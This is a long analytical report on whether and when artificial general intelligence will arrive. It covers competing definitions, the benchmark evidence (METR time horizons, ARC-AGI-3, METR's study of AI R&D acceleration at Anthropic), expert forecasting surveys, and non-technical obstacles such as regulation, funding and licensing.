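# Whether AGI will be achieved, and the non-technical reasons it might not be

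## What counts as AGI, and what it means for it not to arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. "General" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as chess programs, which beat every human at chess but can do nothing else. Several companies, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have made AGI their stated goal. Researchers have argued for years about when it will arrive, and much of that argument is about whether larger models, more processing power and better training methods will be enough. But AGI could also fail to appear, or fail to matter, because legislators forbid it, investors stop paying for it, or the law keeps people from using it.

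Whether any of those outcomes counts as AGI "not arriving" depends on what the term means, and people use it for quite different things.

### The definitions in use

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at RAND Europe (2025) use a similar definition but limit it to cognitive work, so a system can qualify without being able to do physical jobs such as bricklaying. This report uses a definition close to RAND Europe's.

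Surveys of AI researchers use two other terms, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. The forecasters Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders write about "transformative AGI". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers "minimal AGI", a deliberately modest threshold.

| Term | Meaning | Observation that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | On a list of paid work weighted by value, systems running largely on their own beat the people who do more than half of it |
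| HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No task remains at which a person gives better or cheaper results |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation is automatable in full | For each occupation, down to the last, a machine can do the whole job |
| Transformative AGI | AI can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and firms use it at scale | Firms across the economy run AI on nearly all such tasks, at or below what people would cost |
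| Minimal AGI | An artificial agent can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | The agent passes tests of all those tasks, and expert teams then search for months without finding a weak point |

Each of these definitions has a problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, point out that the charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how much counts as "most". The economic value of a task can also change. If AI makes translation nearly free, translation shrinks as a share of what the economy pays for, and the system that mastered it may be no closer to doing "most" economically valuable work than before.

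Definitions of HLMI vary. Sarma and colleagues describe it in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A system that could replace an average worker in 60% of professions would meet the second definition but fall far short of the first. Wording also matters when two descriptions seem logically equivalent. In one large survey, researchers' median forecast for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than their median for HLMI (2047), even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

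Sarma and colleagues also treat full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. But "automatable" describes what machines could do, so a job that the law reserves for humans can still be automatable.

Legg's threshold comes with something closer to a procedure, in which people looking for weak points would have full access to every detail of the system, as The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In an older interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg said that no single exam could be enough, because general intelligence means having no gaps, and someone has to look for gaps deliberately. No model could meet this standard on the day of its launch, and a company could leave the question unsettled indefinitely by refusing outsiders access. Legg also describes a "full AGI" that covers the whole range of human cognition,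 including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

A few definitions are based on the effects of AI systems rather than their abilities. The evaluation group METR lists some that set the threshold at $100 billion in profits or 10% world economic growth. "Transformative AI", an older term than "transformative AGI", is also defined by effects. Holden Karnofsky introduced it in 2016 to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

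### Three stages, and what can stop each

Sarma and colleagues separate three events. *Capability* comes when a system with the given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when widely used products and workflows include that ability. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability and economists transformation, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

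Non-technical obstacles can stop AGI at different stages. Some prevent the capability from being developed. If every developer obeys a law against training models above a certain size, the more powerful system never exists and there is nothing to deploy. A collapse in funding or a cut in the supply of chips can have the same effect.

Even a training ban would not completely stop progress, because developers can get more out of a model they already have. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzle games, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions.

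Professional licensing, by contrast, blocks deployment in a line of work without reducing capability. Suppose a system diagnoses illness better than nearly all doctors, but the law lets only a licensed doctor sign a prescription. The hospital must still employ the doctor, and the changes that would have followed from deploying the system do not happen. Over a longer period, licensing might also slow the development of more capable systems, since companies that cannot sell a system's work have less money to train the next one, but that effect is indirect and other customers may make up the lost revenue.

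The launch of that same model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 shows that the first two stages can happen at different times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that OpenAI delayed releasing the finished model to add safeguards after a security incident in July, submitted it to the US government under a voluntary arrangement, and then gave it to a limited set of business customers first. It kept the most advanced hacking abilities for selected partners. OpenAI started with a small release partly because the model was very large and the company needed time to add enough processing power to serve it. These constraints affected who could use the model and when, but did not make it less capable.

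Transformation can lag well behind deployment. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after firms first adopted electric power. They do not think AI must repeat this delay, because software spreads through the internet almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own rollout. But user numbers measure deployment, and people can use a product every day without their employers reorganising anything around it.

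Financial markets could give early signs of the last stage. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that expectations of explosive growth from AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. The article appeared within days of the announcements that AGI had come, under a headline that the market did not care. Investors can be wrong, however, and they were pricing growth rather than AI's ability.

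The same obstacle can therefore falsify one forecast without affecting another. The charter's AGI, HLMI, minimal AGI and, on the reading above, full automation of labour are all capability milestones. No licensing law could falsify a prediction of minimal AGI by 2028. A prediction of transformative AGI by a given year is far more vulnerable to such a law, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include deployment at scale in their definition.

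### September 2026: had AGI arrived?

GPT-6 Astra can use computer programs much as a person would. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether this model met the definition. Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

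OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called AGI "very poorly defined" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Fortune (2025) had quoted him a year earlier calling it "not a super-useful term".

Brockman's case relied on computer use, which brings it close to the charter's definition, because a program that fills in forms and works through spreadsheets looks more like an employee than one that only gives advice. But the charter requires "most" economically valuable work, and Brockman gave no figure for how much Astra could do. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI in even less measurable terms. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and noted that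 it no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads the remark as a claim about history, that an era can begin before anyone can prove it, much as the smartphone era began with phones that lacked most of what phones do now. That reading seems fair, and it makes the claim very hard to refute. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI", because the public evidence did not show superiority at most economically valuable work.

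Huang's standard is harder to pin down because it has changed. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he made a similar announcement in March, when he cited the popularity of an AI agent called OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that the milestone made little sense and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. The second claim is close to a contradiction, since general intelligence is not supposed to be limited to certain tasks. Nvidia also sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and Huang gave a count of them when he praised the model. His commercial interest is a reason to discount the statement, though it does not make it false.

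The people who disagreed were mostly answering a different claim. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that it would be amazing if Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities", and predicted that testers would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Walsh was using the full-range meaning of AGI, and looking for such tasks is a smaller version of Legg's search for weak points. His objection has little force against the charter's definition, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at an unpaid task that a child can do.

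ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did very well on ARC Prize's games. The foundation called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the criteria. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and "generally smarter than humans", another phrase OpenAI has used, doesn't specify which humans, or smarter at what. Johnson concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her argument is a good one against Brockman, but the lack of a stable definition makes a confident "no" as hard to support as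 a confident "yes".

If AGI means a system that can do most or all cognitive work, the most direct evidence is performance on ordinary jobs, and the launch fell short on that measure. 吴 (2026) noted in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that Astra scored 41.4% on a test modeled on real office processes. Models have improved since, and one test cannot settle the question either way. But nobody in September produced a measurement showing that a system could do more than half of cognitive work. Anyone who prefers Brockman's definition can say that AGI is already here, and the open questions are then about deployment and transformation.

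### Impossible, late, or not built

"AGI will not happen" can mean at least three things. It can mean that no machine could ever do the work, that AGI will arrive after the date someone has named, or that people will know how to build AGI but will not build it. The rest of this report is mainly about the second and third meanings.

The claim that AGI is impossible is about what machines can do, and a single working system would refute it. AGI can be late only relative to a predicted date. If a forecaster predicts AGI for 2030 and it arrives in 2036, the forecast was wrong, and so was anyone who took its absence in 2030 as proof that it could never be built. The six-year delay might have a technical cause, or it might be due to a war or a shortage of electricity.

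The claim that AGI will be possible but not built is about human decisions, and forecasters easily overlook it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a researcher at Oxford, lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" as a common mistake. The two have differed for other technologies, such as supersonic passenger flight. Airlines began flying passengers faster than sound in the 1970s, but none has done so since Concorde retired in 2003. The aircraft worked, but keeping it in the air was no longer worth the money.

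It can be hard to tell at the time whether AGI is being delayed or prevented. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety or social problems before going further. An observer in the first year of such a period could not tell whether it would end after two years, making AGI late, or never end, meaning AGI was possible but nobody built it. Unlike impossibility, prevention also has to be maintained, since a ban must hold every year in every country with the means to break it.

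The three claims need different evidence. A new test result helps show whether machines can do the work, and an opinion poll may help show whether a parliament will forbid it, but neither is much use for the other question. Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive often address only some of the claims. Sarma and colleagues write that their analysis largely assumes that investment and technical improvement will continue. Of the things they list that could break this assumption, only a technical plateau is a failure of the technology itself; the others are too little processing power, tighter credit, public backlash and government intervention.

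## The technical evidence that AGI is near

No existing test shows whether AI matches people across most or all cognitive work, which is what AGI means here. Such a test would need a representative sample of the cognitive work people are paid to do, graded to the standard their employers expect. Researchers rely on partial measures, which since November 2026 have included an outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

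### Time horizons

The most famous of these measures is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is measured. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs the AI on every task six times and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the chance of success falls as tasks get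 longer.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours can also have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

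Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other newer models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

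The tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons matters most when nobody is checking the work. A programmer who reviews each result can discard the failures and run the model again, so even a 50% success rate may save time. Without a reviewer, failures go uncaught and compound over a long project. If a job has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right about 11% of the time.

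Most employers would want a model to succeed more than 80% of the time. Extending the curve through Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons gives horizons of about 5 minutes at 95% reliability and under 20 seconds at 99%, though these figures are only illustrative. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. It does find that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. If both double every 3.6 months and the gap between them is tenfold, a model that completes 12-hour tasks 80% of the time would follow about a year after one that completes them half the time.

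The growth in models' time horizons is better established than their level. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, to 31. It had timed real people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The new collection raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though growth was exponential on both versions. By May this collection was also too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The working-week figure comes from a November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), for which METR added much longer tasks.

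A bigger problem with inferring AGI from the trend is that METR's tasks are mostly about software, and each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. Task lengths are based on people who were new to the work, so an eight-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in a day, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring considered the whole result rather than just automatic tests. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

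### Learning in unfamiliar games

Models have read a huge amount of code, so a long time horizon could partly reflect familiarity. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well in September, removes most of that advantage. Each game is turn-based and comes without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Models are scored against this baseline, so one that finishes a level after many wasted actions scores lower than one that works out the rules quickly.

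*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation launched the test. The best, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

ARC Prize ran Astra in two setups and published both results. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes, so the model must select what will be worth remembering. It scored 99.9% in a setup where two features of OpenAI's own products, retained reasoning and the condensing of long sessions, handled that selection.

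The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Comparing the same settings gives a fairer picture:

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score ("harness" is the industry's term for the software around a model). Its headline is only half right. OpenAI had already tried the same two memory features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a large gain that still left it below the 48% OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. The comparison is rough because the two experiments did not use exactly the same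 games. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the setup with these features is closer to the conditions of the human test. ARC Prize nonetheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

With the memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. It also found that Astra had invented a compact notation to track objects and rules. These results are strong evidence against an old objection to near-term AGI, that language models can only rearrange what they saw in training and will fail at anything new. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, so they don't test whether a model can learn from unclear feedback over months, as someone starting an office job does.

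### METR's study of Anthropic

If AI makes AI research faster, today's scores could soon be out of date. Companies have claimed for some time that AI speeds up their own research, but outsiders had little way to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to one company.

A small METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic provided free use of its models but no payment.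 Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a detailed account.

The main public estimate of the recent speed-up uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one figure. From October 2025, that figure rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offered two explanations for the drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were understated, 1.9 is probably too high.

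The team guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other non-AI factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

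Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

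*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR was also less reassuring than Anthropic about the company's mid-July models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

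The result surprised some well-informed people. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI).

Not everyone accepts that AI caused Anthropic's recent speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread dating from 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that progress at the frontier had already doubled in speed once, in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of progress rose by about the same factor. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because coding agents were too weak at the time. Perhaps Anthropic got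 the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is consistent with part of this, since it found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

This is a good objection to the idea that the test scores alone prove AI-driven acceleration. It also fits METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. But METR's 80% estimate concerns why progress was still fast in October 2026, and most of the evidence for it is redacted, so the public cannot currently decide between the two explanations.

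Alternatively, progress may have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced a more powerful family of models called Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks this is a defensible reading of the public models' scores, but that the unreleased models METR included rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well, which would still mean some lasting acceleration.

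"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at the top as at the bottom. Tests can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right, which makes further progress hard to see.

A separate, small experiment avoids the redactions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. However, it used only one task, which could be scored by timing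 the script.

### Would the acceleration compound?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title from the Anthropic study. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and did not work on that study. She notes that research is only one source of progress. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose better algorithms used to supply half of the growth. To double total growth while compute grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast, because three times one-half, plus the unchanged half from compute, is two. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up and uses a range of 2 to 3.

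Researchers must also test their ideas, and the tests need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in a standard economic formula:

research progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in progress, so two to three times the progress needs four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times the labour. Cotra estimates that each Anthropic researcher now works as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

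The estimate of a tenfold increase in labour depends heavily on its inputs. If the rate for all developers, 1.4, is right and AI accounts for 80% of the excess, AI has raised overall progress by about a third. The same calculation, with algorithms supplying half of past growth, then gives a less than threefold increase in labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The staff's own figure is weak support for the higher estimate, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and some of the available measures overstate it. For example, Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

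The next part of the argument is that better models make researchers faster, so they produce even better models sooner. Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond people in nearly every field) within a year. AGI would presumably come earlier. This is much sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including in the scenario *AI 2027*.

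Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before METR's study, but is less sure that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. One possible limit is compute for experiments. In Cotra's formula, if that compute stays fixed, each further doubling of research progress takes four times as much labour. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If an experiment needs a thousand chips for a week, a cleverer researcher may choose a better experiment but cannot run that one faster. Davidson reasons that a twofold speed-up has already happened without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest versions of the objection, though the limit could still appear later.

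Some algorithms may also show their advantage only in very large training runs. However fast researchers could think, they would then have to wait for bigger data centres to find or use the next improvement. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence from people who saw the internal data, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion.

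The work that AI cannot do sets another limit. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole project can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the other nine-tenths instantly. In AI research, the remaining tenth would probably include deciding which ideas deserve a large share of a company's compute.

### Checkable and open-ended work

The most serious technical doubt about near-term AGI is that models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and whatever earned a reward is strengthened. This works well in mathematics and programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is hard to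 define and may take a long time to confirm.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level math problems. It also credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

A model that can prove new theorems is contributing to original intellectual work. But proofs, unlike most work, can be checked automatically. A manager who receives a thousand business plans has no checker to pick out the good ones, whereas an AI can make a thousand bad attempts at a theorem and use only compute, because a checker will reject them and accept a correct proof.

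METR's November update included tasks much closer to the manager's problem, and models were weaker at them. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America also reports some progress. METR rated the best models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

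The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Two of the six had the highest scores of any model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, easily checked tasks. Astra's score of 41.4% on simulated office processes in September fits the same pattern.

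Programming offers the best evidence that the gap can close. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. So vague instructions are not in themselves a lasting obstacle. But a model can check whether its code runs even when the request was unclear, and it has much less to check in a legal strategy or a hiring decision.

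Models may fall short at office work partly because they lack context. A model that starts each job afresh doesn't remember old conversations or know which rules people ignore, as an experienced employee does. Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that better memory can make a large difference without a new kind of model. If missing context is the main problem, developers might solve it quickly. Poor judgement would be harder to fix, because they would first need a reliable way to tell good judgement from bad. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

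## What forecasters predict and what their forecasts leave out

Forecasters have to turn partial measures like these into dates, and their published dates run from 2027 to the second half of the century. They disagree about the technology and define AGI differently. A less obvious difference is that some try to allow for everything that governments, investors and armies might do in the meantime, while others make conditional forecasts, which give a probability that holds only under some assumption, such as that nobody deliberately slows development.

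### How wording moved a date by 69 years

For some years the best-known forecast came from a survey of published AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its median dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour, which concerns every occupation. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), the HLMI date combines the answers of 1,714 researchers, which also implied a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. These figures are now out of date, since respondents gave them before the first reasoning models came out, and opinion was already changing fast. Sarma and colleagues note that the same survey a year earlier had produced dates of 2060 and 2164.

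Since a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, the 69-year gap can't be a disagreement about technology. More likely, the two words bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests something small and well defined, such as translating a page, and AI already does many of those. "Occupation" suggests a whole person with colleagues, clients and legal duties, and forecasters asked when machines could do every occupation will think of the hardest one. Smaller changes in wording also matter, and Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing the same milestone differently at ten to 15 years. Surveys like this are decent evidence of which way opinion is moving, but they can't reliably show in which decade AGI will arrive.

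The survey's questions leave out most non-technical obstacles. Grace's team asked what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt, and the forecasts are conditional on science continuing undisrupted, which excludes a major war and probably a ban on research. Respondents may have considered such obstacles anyway. Someone estimating when a machine could fully replace a surgeon may well think of hospital boards and malpractice law. If so, the 2116 date includes some allowance for law and custom, but nobody can tell how much.

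### Forecasts meant to cover every obstacle

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks more precise questions and asks them more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month and explain their reasoning in writing. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and presented it as a three-year project in *Introducing LEAP*. The same questions go to about 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers each round, or "wave". LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half of them study the economy or policy for a living, so they ought to be alert to obstacles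 outside the laboratory.

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition is stricter than matching people across most cognitive work, since a system that beat the best lawyers and programmers would still fail if it were only average at one office job.

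The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. They gave that date on the condition that AGI arrives this century. The overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. By the same arithmetic it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% in the late 2050s. (These are approximations, because they multiply the medians of two separate sets of answers.)

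LEAP's experts seem to think that AI could change society greatly without meeting this standard. In the same wave, they forecast AI's impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, they gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10. That is well above their median forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though averages and medians are not strictly comparable.

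In principle, the AGI forecast covers laws, slowdowns, wars and shortages, because panelists had to consider anything that might prevent AGI. Under the forecast's definition, a system would not count as AGI if the company kept it to itself or a government would not let the company sell it. A chip shortage could also delay AGI by pushing running costs above the definition's limit, but professional licensing laws would not affect whether a system counted.

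Wave 8 included a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary of the wave gives no results for it. The summary therefore doesn't show how much weight the panelists gave to each obstacle. The 20% left over from the headline 80% could mostly reflect doubt about the technology, or mostly an expectation that governments will forbid it.

LEAP's panelists were forecasting whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, because that is how LEAP will settle the question. A panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI should name a later date than the one when they expect AGI to arrive. The arguments of September 2026 over whether AGI had arrived show that agreement could take a while.

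The institute misreported a similar question in an earlier LEAP wave. It asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and expects everyone on the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to if it doesn't. The expert's median forecast of the share is zero rather than 30%, because there is a 70% chance that nobody chooses "rapid".

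That earlier question also left out law. Another forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...*, quotes the instructions, which told panelists to consider "the development of AI capabilities, not adoption" and listed regulation and social norms among the possible obstacles. So LEAP forecasts from the same experts may differ in whether they account for regulation.

In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June, respondents forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The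 order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

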